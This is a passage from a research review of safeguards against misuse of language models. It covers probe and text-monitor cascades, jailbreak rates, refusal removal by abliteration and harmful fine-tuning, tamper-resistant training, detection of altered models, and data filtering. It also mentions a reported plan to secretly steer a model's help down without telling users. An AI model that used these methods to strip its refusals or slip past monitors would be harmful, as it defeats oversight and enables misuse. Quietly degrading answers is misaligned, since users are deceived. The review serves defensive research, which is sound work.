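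A similar test on the smallest model included text monitors. With Qwen3Guard blocking, the AIM jailbreak succeeded at a rate of 0.022 and refusal suppression at 0.016, compared with 0.022 and 0.035 with the probe. Most of the benefit seems to come from having a second check that the jailbreak and the fine-tuning haven't already defeated.

### Probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind has put probes into public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind them, which aimed to detect prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is hard because legitimate security work looks much like an attack, and the prompts can be up to a million tokens long.

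A probe that averages its scores over all tokens fails on long prompts. If 20 tokens in a prompt of 100,000 score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is about −1. The probe the researchers chose takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest, which would be 5 here. But longer prompts contain more windows, which gives more chances for a false alarm. One variant that used the highest token scores flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

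The next table gives error rates in per cent. The Gemini models are text monitors, which received the prompt with instructions to classify it.

| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Newly generated attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.05 | 99.13 | 70.48 | 47.56 | 6.18 |
| Chosen probe | 0.7 | 3.03 | 2.41 | 42.46 | 2.64 |
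| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 55.41 | 10.64 | 41.76 | 3.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 6.06 | 8.74 | 20.65 | 2.04 |

A better probe design almost removed the problem with long prompts without any training on them. Training on long prompts also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues describe their best probes as comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash. That is fair for the weighted error, which counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, but less fair for the newly generated attacks, where the chosen probe missed twice as many as Flash did.

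A *cascade* uses the probe for easy cases and the text monitor for hard ones. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and otherwise sends it to the text monitor. In the tests, a cascade with Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although most of the differences in error were within the uncertainty. Kramár and colleagues don't report error rates from live use, and they say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

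### Probes in Claude

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the system of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a linear probe reads the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it writes. To avoid reacting to a single odd token, it smooths its scores over neighbouring ones. When the result passes a threshold, a text monitor built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the prompt and answer together, and the system combines the two scores:

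z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_text.

If the probe gives 2 and the text monitor gives −3, the final score is −0.25. With a threshold of zero, the final classification would match the text monitor's rather than the probe's.

The researchers ran the system on real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025 in a *shadow deployment*, which records what a system would do without affecting users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the text monitor, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's original system led to a 0.38% increase in refusals and needed 23.7% more computation, compared with about 1% more computation for the new system.

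The probe doesn't explain the drop in refusals, because a cascade of two text monitors that Cunningham and colleagues built before adding the probe refused even less traffic, at 0.036%. The probe did clearly cut the compute needed for that cascade to about an eighth.

The evidence on security is encouraging but limited. In 198,000 attempts, paid testers found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all eight target questions. Testers of an earlier system had found 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would expect to find about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none if discoveries were independent. The two tests also covered different Claude models.

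A separate experiment supports combining the two kinds of monitor. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from attempted jailbreaks, a probe and a text monitor together let through fewer attacks than either alone, or than two text monitors together. The probe's scores also matched the text monitor's less closely than the two text monitors' scores matched each other, so the probe and text monitor probably made different mistakes. The researchers used the test data to choose how to weight each monitor's scores, which favours the combination, but equal weights did nearly as well.

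Anthropic also argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. Google's results only partly support this, because the chosen probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Flash but more of the newly generated attacks. The case for combining probes with text monitors is stronger because it doesn't depend on either being hard to fool.

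Anthropic has since extended the approach to cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was deploying probes to flag possible misuse in real time and expanding its ability to block malicious traffic.

Steering's early use as a product safeguard went less well. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes Anthropic's announcement that Claude Fable 5 would limit its help with developing frontier AI models through methods including steering vectors, without telling the user. After strong objections to the secrecy, Anthropic replaced this within 48 hours with a visible switch to an older model. Steering makes such secrecy easy because a user who gets a worse answer can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the operator has suppressed it.

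### One model version at a time

Developers also use probes to check models before release. But *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can pass both output tests and a fixed probe and still be easy to change into a harmful one.

Probes are harder to reuse across versions of a model than text monitors. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on how a particular version arranges its representations, and that researchers had not systematically tested whether probes stay reliable after routine updates. A text monitor needs only the conversation, so a company with ten fine-tuned versions of one base model could use the same monitor for all of them. It would have to recheck a probe on each version and perhaps retrain it.

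## Which safeguards survive when others fine-tune open weights?

A developer that hosts its own model can recheck a probe after every update and add a filter when an attack gets through. Once it publishes the weights, it can do neither for the copies that other people run. Tse and colleagues point out that the developer also can no longer see how people use the model, so it may never learn of misuse. Users can remove the developer's filters, and the developer can't recall the weights, so any protection it wants to guarantee has to be in the weights and survive further training.

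One skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, so most people who want an unsafe model don't need to do it themselves. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) cites a survey in which Benjamin Sokhansanj counted 8,608 repositories of such models on Hugging Face. The modified models complied with 74% to 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may also be able to use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

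### Removal and erosion

The simplest way to remove safeguards deliberately is to fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. An attacker can also edit the weights directly. A method nicknamed *abliteration* relies on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in the hidden states largely controls whether a language model refuses. If r is that direction, scaled to length one, the attacker changes each matrix W that writes to the hidden states to

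W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W.

To remove refusal, an attacker projects the direction r out of a layer's output. If r is (1, 0) and the output would have been (3, 4), it becomes (0, 4). Hatami and colleagues used a similar projection to make an image classifier forget a class.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on medical dialogue has no reason to want help with weapons, but the training can still weaken the model's refusals, as harmless fine-tuning did to Guan and colleagues' DPO models. Accidental and deliberate weakening need different remedies, because the clinic will probably run a safety test or use a training method that preserves refusals if someone offers it one, while an attacker will ignore both.

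### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested both cases on 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against tampering or jailbreaks. The nine kinds of tampering were two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, and an attack that leaves the weights unchanged but disturbs the internal vectors while the model runs.

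The researchers scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how far they complied and how specific and convincing they were. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result, as long as accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general exam, fell by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, an attack can seem successful even if it has mostly wrecked the model. One unrestricted attack on Qwen3-8B cut its exam accuracy from 59% to 18%.

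Every model failed, with the most effective attack on each producing a harmfulness score above 0.74. That attack was usually a form of *jailbreak-tuning*, which fine-tunes the model to comply with jailbreak prompts. Jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.84, but ordinary harmful fine-tuning with LoRA averaged 0.81, so an attacker gains little from the more elaborate method. In a smaller follow-up, larger models were no safer. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the eight-billion-parameter version.

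Two of the five hardened models did slightly better than the rest. The first used CRL, which extends circuit breakers by training the model to keep its representations of harmful and harmless text apart. After harmless fine-tuning, its average harmfulness was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. After malicious attacks, the CRL model and the undefended model both averaged 0.85. The second used TAR, which trains against simulated attacks. It lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the model's exam accuracy before any attack was only about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that loss came from ignoring the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

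Four of the five defences, all except TAR, redirect or disturb hidden states during training, so targeting representations was not enough to make a defence last.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues then applied seven defences to each of three models. Two of these, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the exam accuracy of the Llama models to between 0.07 and 0.09, yet malicious attacks still produced average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70. The results were better against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps with 2% harmful data. The researchers tuned the settings of two defences, and one of them, Booster, lowered the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Neither tuned defence kept the score below 0.82 on any model against full-strength fine-tuning. Such defences may therefore help a careless developer whose data contain a few harmful examples, but they don't stop an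 attacker.

### Training against a simulated attacker

TAR and Booster are both forms of *tamper-resistant training*, in which the developer simulates later fine-tuning while training the model. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, write the general objective as

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h).

θ is the weights the developer will release, and L_align is a loss that is lower when the model is safe and useful. SimAttack fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data D_h, producing the attacked weights θ′. R is a penalty on the attacked copy, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. The developer adjusts θ to lower the whole sum, so that the model behaves well before an attack and responds to one in the desired way.

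Booster penalises a model by how much one simulated fine-tuning step lowers its error on harmful answers. Suppose two candidate models both start with an error of 5. The simulated step lowers the first model's error to 3 and the second's to 4.8, so the penalties are 2 and 0.2, and training favours the second. But the objective doesn't include the error after a thousand steps, by which time both models might have reached 1.

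Other methods are designed to make a successful attack useless. CTRAP trains the model so that, after a simulated step of harmful fine-tuning, it answers ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token. An attacker who removes the refusals is supposed to end up with a broken model.

Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences against an attacker who keeps fine-tuning. They applied each defence to four models, then fine-tuned each model on 9,000 harmful examples for three full passes, at three learning rates. In all 72 defended runs, the final model was more harmful than the released one, by an average of 0.372 on the same 0-to-1 scale. For Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 after fine-tuning, and the undefended model scored 0.528.

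Counting a defence as failed whenever harmfulness ends higher than it started is a weak test, since the smallest increase was only 0.022. With the VAA defence, Zephyr-7B's harmfulness never rose above 0.069. But VAA had also reduced that model's score on general tasks from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack began, much as TAR had damaged Llama. Some attacks also left the attacker with a much less capable model. On Qwen3-8B with VAA, harmfulness ended at 0.241, while the general score fell from 0.455 to 0.255.

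Protecting open weights is difficult because the developer must commit to a defence before release, and the attacker can then choose how long to train. Simulating longer attacks during training takes more compute, and the attacker can still add more steps. Papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but independent testers have confirmed only several hundred, according to an estimate by Casper and colleagues cited by Hossain, Kowal and colleagues. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that defences tested only against fine-tuning can also fail against changes that need no training.

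*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the developer leaves most of the weights open for training but freezes, encrypts or otherwise protects a small safety-critical part. Its threat model excludes attackers who delete, bypass or replace that part, on the grounds that this would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That may be true, but the whole scheme depends on it, and an attacker who has the rest of the model has every reason to try to get around the protection.

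### When harmless training breaks a guard model

A ready-made text monitor such as Qwen3Guard, also called a *guard model*, is an output-level control on the chatbot it protects, but it relies on its own representations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes how IBM made one by fine-tuning its Granite 3.0 chat models. Starting from a chat model worked better than starting from a base model. IBM's developers suggest this is because earlier safety training had already taught the chat model to separate desirable from undesirable outcomes.

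A company may want to fine-tune its guard for a particular field, such as medicine or law. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) simulated this by training three guards on 2,000 harmless instruction-following examples, and also tested a repair, described below. The separation score is the distance between the average vectors for harmful and harmless prompts, divided by the spread within each group.

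| Guard model | Harmful prompts refused: original, fine-tuned, with repair | Separation score: original, fine-tuned, with repair |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85%, 0%, 75% | 0.68, 0.00, 0.55 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 5%, 15%, 25% | 0.62, 0.47, 0.54 |
| WildGuard | 35%, 5%, 20% | 0.97, 1.01, 1.08 |

Granite Guardian went from refusing 17 of 20 harmful prompts to refusing none. It produced incoherent text rather than complying. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues explain this with a *specialization hypothesis*: a guard model concentrates its safety representations in a few directions, which is efficient but means that disturbing those directions destroys its whole ability to classify. In Granite Guardian, 77% of the change in the hidden states fell within 32 directions that the researchers had identified as important for safety.

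That figure is weaker support than it seems. The researchers found the 32 directions partly by looking for those along which their test prompts varied most, and ordinary fine-tuning tends to move a model along such directions too, as Sondej and colleagues found for unlearning. Incoherent output and a separation of exactly zero could also mean that the training broke the model in general. Of the other two guards, WildGuard refused less often even though its separation score rose. LlamaGuard appeared to refuse more often, but the test searched for refusal phrases, and this guard normally answers "safe" or "unsafe", so its refusal rates probably mean little.

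Whatever the explanation, harmless training can disable a guard, so a company that adapts one should test it again on harmful prompts before relying on it.

The proposed repair adds a penalty to the fine-tuning objective:

L = L_task + λ‖F ⊙ Uᵀ(h − h₀)‖².

Here h₀ and h are the hidden states of the original and fine-tuned guards on a set of safety prompts, averaged over the prompts and summed over several layers. Uᵀ picks out the movement along the 32 directions, and F gives more weight to those that the prompts activate most strongly. The penalty's strength, λ, rises when the new task conflicts with it. On a larger set of tests, fine-tuning without the penalty raised the success rate of harmful prompts against WildGuard from 9.2% to 17.1%, while fine-tuning with it lowered the rate to 3.6%. This representation-level control worked, but only the person doing the fine-tuning can apply it,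 so it can prevent accidental loss of safeguards but not deliberate removal.

### Detecting an altered model

A company that downloads a model from a public site may not know whether someone has altered it. Comparing the file with the developer's original reveals any change, including harmless ones such as storing the weights at lower precision. Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, built a scanner called AMS (Activation-based Model Scanner) to find changes that affect safety. It runs 16 pairs of similar prompts through the model, such as a request to build an explosive at home and a request to build a birdhouse, and finds the direction between the two group averages. It then measures

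separation = (μ₊ − μ₋)/σ,

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of harmful and harmless prompts along that direction and σ is their typical spread. If the averages are 9 and 1 and the spread is 2, the separation is 4. A model passes above 3.5 and gets the most serious warning below 2. A second check compares the direction with the one in a trusted copy of the original, and requires a cosine similarity above 0.8.

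The scan takes less than a minute and doesn't require the model to write any answers. Messenger tried it on 14 models and found four kinds of alteration. The last column comes from a separate test with 20 harmful requests.

| Kind of change | Example | Separation | Direction compared with the original | Rate of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | Llama-3.1-8B base model | 0.69 | – | 75% |
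| Refusal direction removed from the weights | Llama-3.1-8B, abliterated | 3.33 | Similarity as low as 0.30 | 93% |
| Refusal direction rotated | Gemma-2-9B, abliterated | 4.54 | Similarity as low as 0.70 | 100% |
| Behaviour fine-tuned | DarkIdol, based on Llama-3.1-8B | 5.45 | Preserved | 97% |

The separation test catches the first two examples. Messenger reports that the second check catches the altered Gemma model, but whether it does depends on which layers it examines. At the layer where the prompts separate best, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, both within the scanner's limits.

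Neither check detects DarkIdol. Its separation between harmful and harmless requests is close to the original Llama model's 5.67 and stays high at every layer tested, yet it answers the harmful requests anyway. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found image classifiers that still represented a class in the encoder after they had stopped predicting it. In both cases someone changed the behaviour while leaving the representation largely intact, so inspecting only the representation leads to the wrong conclusion about the behaviour.

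AMS has other limits. Messenger classified each of 14 models using thresholds set on the other 13, and the results matched the models' labels 71% of the time. Some of the errors reflect poor labels. For example, one standard Mistral model failed the scan and also complied with 95% of harmful requests. But the measurements were imprecise enough that the margin of error included the pass mark for 62% of them. Messenger recommends using the scanner as a quick first check, followed by ordinary tests of the model's answers.

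### Fine-tuning for the worst case before release

If attackers can remove a model's refusals, testing those refusals before release shows little about what they could do with the model. OpenAI therefore attacked its own gpt-oss model before publishing it in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this *malicious fine-tuning* in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

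Researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward an open-weight model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to 0% without reducing the model's general abilities. They then tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology by training it to use a web browser and to work on specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. They gave it similar training for cyberattacks, using hacking competitions.

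The released model scored zero on a set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above human experts on those questions, though it still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols. Refusals were the wrong thing to measure because they didn't show what someone could get out of the model's representation. Testing the model after fine-tuning did measure this, much as a linear probe does for an image encoder, except that fine-tuning trained the whole model.

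OpenAI compared these results with those of o3, a hosted model that it had judged below its "High" risk level, meaning too weak to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. It scored slightly higher than existing open models on some tests, so Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk. They may have overstated the increase, because they didn't give the competing models the same malicious training. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

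This kind of test gives the developer a better basis for deciding whether to publish, while the decision can still be reversed, but it doesn't make the model harder to misuse. The result also applies to a particular attacker at a particular time, and training methods will improve while the published weights stay available. Comparing each release with existing open models can also miss a growing risk. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even if each release looks acceptable by itself.

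In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues recommend requiring worst-case fine-tuning tests before any frontier open-weight release. They would also test other modifications, such as steering and merging models, and repeat the affected tests after any important change to the model. They cite evidence that the gap between what a model does with its safeguards and what it can do without them widens with model size. Refusal tests would then be more misleading for larger models.

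### Who can still act

The original developer has the most power before release. It can withhold the weights, or open access in stages to give defenders time to prepare. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) supports choosing the most open option that the evidence allows at each stage. After full release, the developer can do little more than publish warnings and better versions.

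Sites that distribute models can remove altered copies or check who downloads them, but people can share the files elsewhere. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on the original's use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. Investigators can sometimes work out which base model a copy came from, though a determined person can hide this. Businesses that build on open models can add their own filters and repeat safety tests after fine-tuning. Some safeguards work outside the model, such as requiring companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences.

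Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, has to evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. Tse and colleagues note that releasing the model under an open licence doesn't remove these duties. But a provider that can't see how people use its model will have trouble finding incidents to report.

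Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, European Commission guidelines published in July 2025 suggest checking whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes far less. The attack by Zloczower and colleagues processed 27,000 examples, counting repeats. Even at 500 tokens each, that is 13.5 million tokens, about a millionth of the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3.1. By that measure, a person could remove a model's refusals without becoming its provider, although a regulator might argue that the change in risk was significant anyway. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible for harmful modifications, and an anonymous uploader is unlikely to comply with the rules either way.

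## Can a capability be kept out of the representation by withholding data?

The safeguards in the last section failed because they tried to suppress abilities the model already had. Data filtering removes material before training, so the representation forms without it. Casper and colleagues consider this promising because models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first stage, in which they learn to predict text. But filtering doesn't always keep an ability out. When image encoders were retrained without a class of images, a detector built on their representations could still identify that class with 77% accuracy.

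### Filtering out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. The filter first checks each document against a list of specialist terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two terms and went straight into the training data. A small language model can then review the rest and remove only those that look hazardous, but for most of the training the researchers skipped this step and removed every document with two or more terms, because they preferred losing harmless text to missing hazardous text. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

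Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model has learned. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, far above chance. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a test in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored near chance on this test, and their general knowledge didn't suffer. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but models with circuit breakers scored lower still.

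Filtering had a much clearer advantage under fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on 305 million tokens of hazardous text over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this better than the models with circuit breakers, and the researchers reported a more than tenfold advantage over earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers but left the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology unchanged, presumably because these models had no suppressed knowledge to recover.

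These models were fairly weak. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered version reached 50% on WMDP biology, so filtering only had to keep out a modest amount of knowledge. The results don't show whether filtering would work as well in a model that can plan experiments.

### What the filter did not stop

A model can still use information withheld from its training data if that information appears in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about dangerous biology well. Circuit breakers prevented this, and combining them with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the passage. The researchers add that a person who can search for the right passage could read it without the model's help, which limits how much this weakness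 matters.

For a hosted model, the same weakness can be useful. A company could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive research only for users it trusts. The company would then control access to the documents rather than to the representation.

Filtering also seems to work less well on tendencies than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and found that these models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes filtering as more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

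The researchers also added false information about dangerous biology to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them guess. The underlying difficulty, according to Tse and colleagues, is that nobody has established which training content leads to which capabilities.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Hazardous information can appear in a document that is mostly about something else. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) use this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to argue for filtering individual tokens. Their classifier marks the unwanted tokens in each document. The developer can then leave these tokens in the text but not train the model to predict them, or replace them with a placeholder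 so the model never sees them.

The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model would need only one seven-thousandth as much training compute to predict medical text as badly as the largest model trained with the marked tokens replaced. To match a model of the same size trained with whole documents removed, it would need about one thirtieth as much. Both methods became more effective as models grew. The largest models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, and token filtering only slightly reduced their knowledge of biology.

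The 7,000-fold figure measures how badly the model predicts medical text, not how hard it is to teach the model medicine afterwards. A model that was never trained to produce medical words will assign them very low probabilities, even where its other knowledge would help, but a little training can correct that. When the researchers fine-tuned their largest models on medical text, the model trained with replaced tokens needed 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU to catch up with the unfiltered model, while the model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many.

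Token filtering also didn't stop the model from recognizing medical content. A linear probe on the filtered models could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as a probe on the unfiltered model, and the difference shrank as the models got larger. But probes did much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the filtered models mainly separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That distinction is enough for learning to refuse. After refusal training, the model with replaced tokens declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents confused the two kinds of question and refused both at similar rates.

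A developer can also train the model to be worse at predicting the removed material. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models on filtered text but used one step in every 50 to make the model worse at predicting some of the filtered-out medical documents. In a model with about a billion parameters, this raised the amount of medical text needed to catch up with an unfiltered model from 0.10 million tokens to 2.09 million, with little effect on general text. Adding RMU to the filtered model after training raised it only to 0.15 million.

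An attacker would need about twenty novels' worth of medical text instead of one, which is a large improvement but still a small obstacle. In a longer attack, the advantage over token filtering disappeared on medical exam questions, though the model stayed weaker than one with only document filtering.

### Putting a capability in a removable part

Filtering forces a developer to choose one set of abilities for everyone. A company that wants to offer virology to vaccine researchers and cybersecurity to network defenders would have to train a separate model for each group. *Gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant to avoid this by directing what a model learns about a subject into a part of the network that the developer can later switch off.

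Confining hazardous knowledge to parts of a model that can be deleted may also work better than filtering when the classifier makes mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a classifier built for *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The researchers reserved some parts of a small model for biology and let articles labelled as biology update only those parts. After deleting those parts, they had to fine-tune the model on 92 million tokens of biology to restore its original performance, compared with 85 to 92 million after filtering and 13 million after RMU. The method made training on general knowledge about 6% slower.

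Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend this to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. The relevant part of a layer computes

h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σ_i m_i E_i(h_in),

where E₁ is the shared core, each E_i is a module, and m_i is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. A batch of virology text passes through the core and the virology module. Training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time. On ordinary text, training always updates the core, and sometimes switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without it. To remove virology, the operator sets that module's m_i to zero.

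Roland and colleagues score each model by its *compute ratio*, the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same error. A ratio of 1 means the model performs as well as one trained on all the data. The first three rows of the table come from a test on children's stories, with story topics standing in for capabilities. The fourth comes from an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

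| Measure | Data filtering | GRAM |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Topics the developer kept | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| One topic the developer removed | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Removed subjects in real text, with half the labels missing | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Training runs needed for five sets of abilities | 5 | 1 |

With complete labels, GRAM closely matched filtering on the real subjects too. With half the labels missing, it removed much more than filtering did. The researchers think that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also takes in most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject. With filtering, whatever the filter misses goes into the shared representation.

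The removed story topic still had a ratio of about 0.6 with either method. Training on thousands of other stories already gives a model most of what it needs to continue a new kind. In later tests with models of up to five billion parameters, the gap on removed subjects widened with model size, while performance on general text stayed close to an ordinary model's.

In the 800-million-parameter model, half of the batches on sensitive subjects also updated the core. So GRAM, unlike filtering, lets the core learn from some of this text. The core resisted fine-tuning about as well as a filtered model, but the attack used only about half a million tokens, one six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. Nobody has yet shown that the separation survives instruction tuning or a much longer attack.

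GRAM's modules also worked well together, so four modules can provide 16 combinations of abilities. Small adapters trained separately on a filtered core worked about as well individually, but got worse when the researchers combined them. A company can keep all the modules on its own servers and switch them on for approved customers, or delete some before publishing the weights.

The separation has to start early in training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a model that had already learned it. After those parts were deleted, but before a further step to clean up what was left, the model still answered 64.3% of the WMDP biology questions correctly.

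### Models of proteins and genomes

Some developers of protein language models leave viral data out of the training set to make misuse harder, which is one of the most direct uses of filtering. These models learn by filling in hidden parts of protein sequences, much as a chatbot's base model learns by predicting words. Scientists usually publish the models' weights, and other researchers use the representations to predict how proteins behave.

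Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training models of the ESM-2 design, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. One test measured the rank correlation between the models' predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but only by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way.

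That is close to the ideal result for a shared representation, since most users lose nothing. But the averages hide large differences between virus families. One family accounted for about three quarters of the largest model's loss in one comparison, and for most other families the effect on mutation predictions was too uncertain to establish. The researchers trained each model only once. They also measured skill with viral proteins in general, which is very different from the ability to cause harm.

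Fine-tuning on the withheld sequences restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took at most 24 exaFLOPs (24 × 10¹⁸ calculations), or less than $80 of computing time. The smallest models recovered almost immediately. The attack slightly harmed performance on other proteins, but much less than it improved performance on viral ones. Even fine-tuning on measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed, closed part of the gap in predicting mutations.

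Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. The model's outputs barely predicted the measured effects of mutations in human viruses, with an average correlation of 0.034. But a linear probe on its internal representations reached 0.159, about the same as an unfiltered protein model reached from its outputs. As with the image classifiers, someone could extract more from the representation than the outputs showed.

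Part of the probe's success may have come from the measurements it was trained on. To check this, Wei and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Llama 3.1, a language model without specific training on DNA. Evo 2's score was 53% higher, which implies that the Llama probe reached about 0.10. A representation unrelated to viruses therefore provided roughly two thirds of the signal. The rest is better evidence that Evo 2 had learned something relevant from other organisms. Wei and colleagues describe the correlations as modest and don't consider the model readily exploitable.

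They also tested whether fine-tuning on some viruses improves predictions for others. When they trained Evo 2 on some species of virus, it quickly became good at predicting the sequences of a related species they had held back. Improvement was much harder to get when they held back an entire genus, a wider group of species. In one case the model improved by about a fifth but still did worse than on familiar material, and in the other it did not improve significantly.

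This fits a result from the ESM-2 study, where leaving out some families of viruses mostly affected those families. General biological features seem to help with questions about how any protein works, while the details of a sequence have to come from close relatives. Filtering out one species is therefore nearly useless, because its relatives remain, but removing a wide group can have a real effect. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the withheld data.

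### Why the strongest safeguard can be cheap to undo

O'Brien and colleagues present data filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard available, but Maiwald and colleagues undid it for the price of a meal in a good restaurant. These claims are compatible because filtering can be harder to undo than other safeguards and still be cheap to undo. An experiment by Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, supports both. They trained chess models without teaching them how to reply to check. To learn the skill later, these models needed 5 to 20 times as much training as models that had learned it and then had it removed, but less than 1% of what a new model would have needed.

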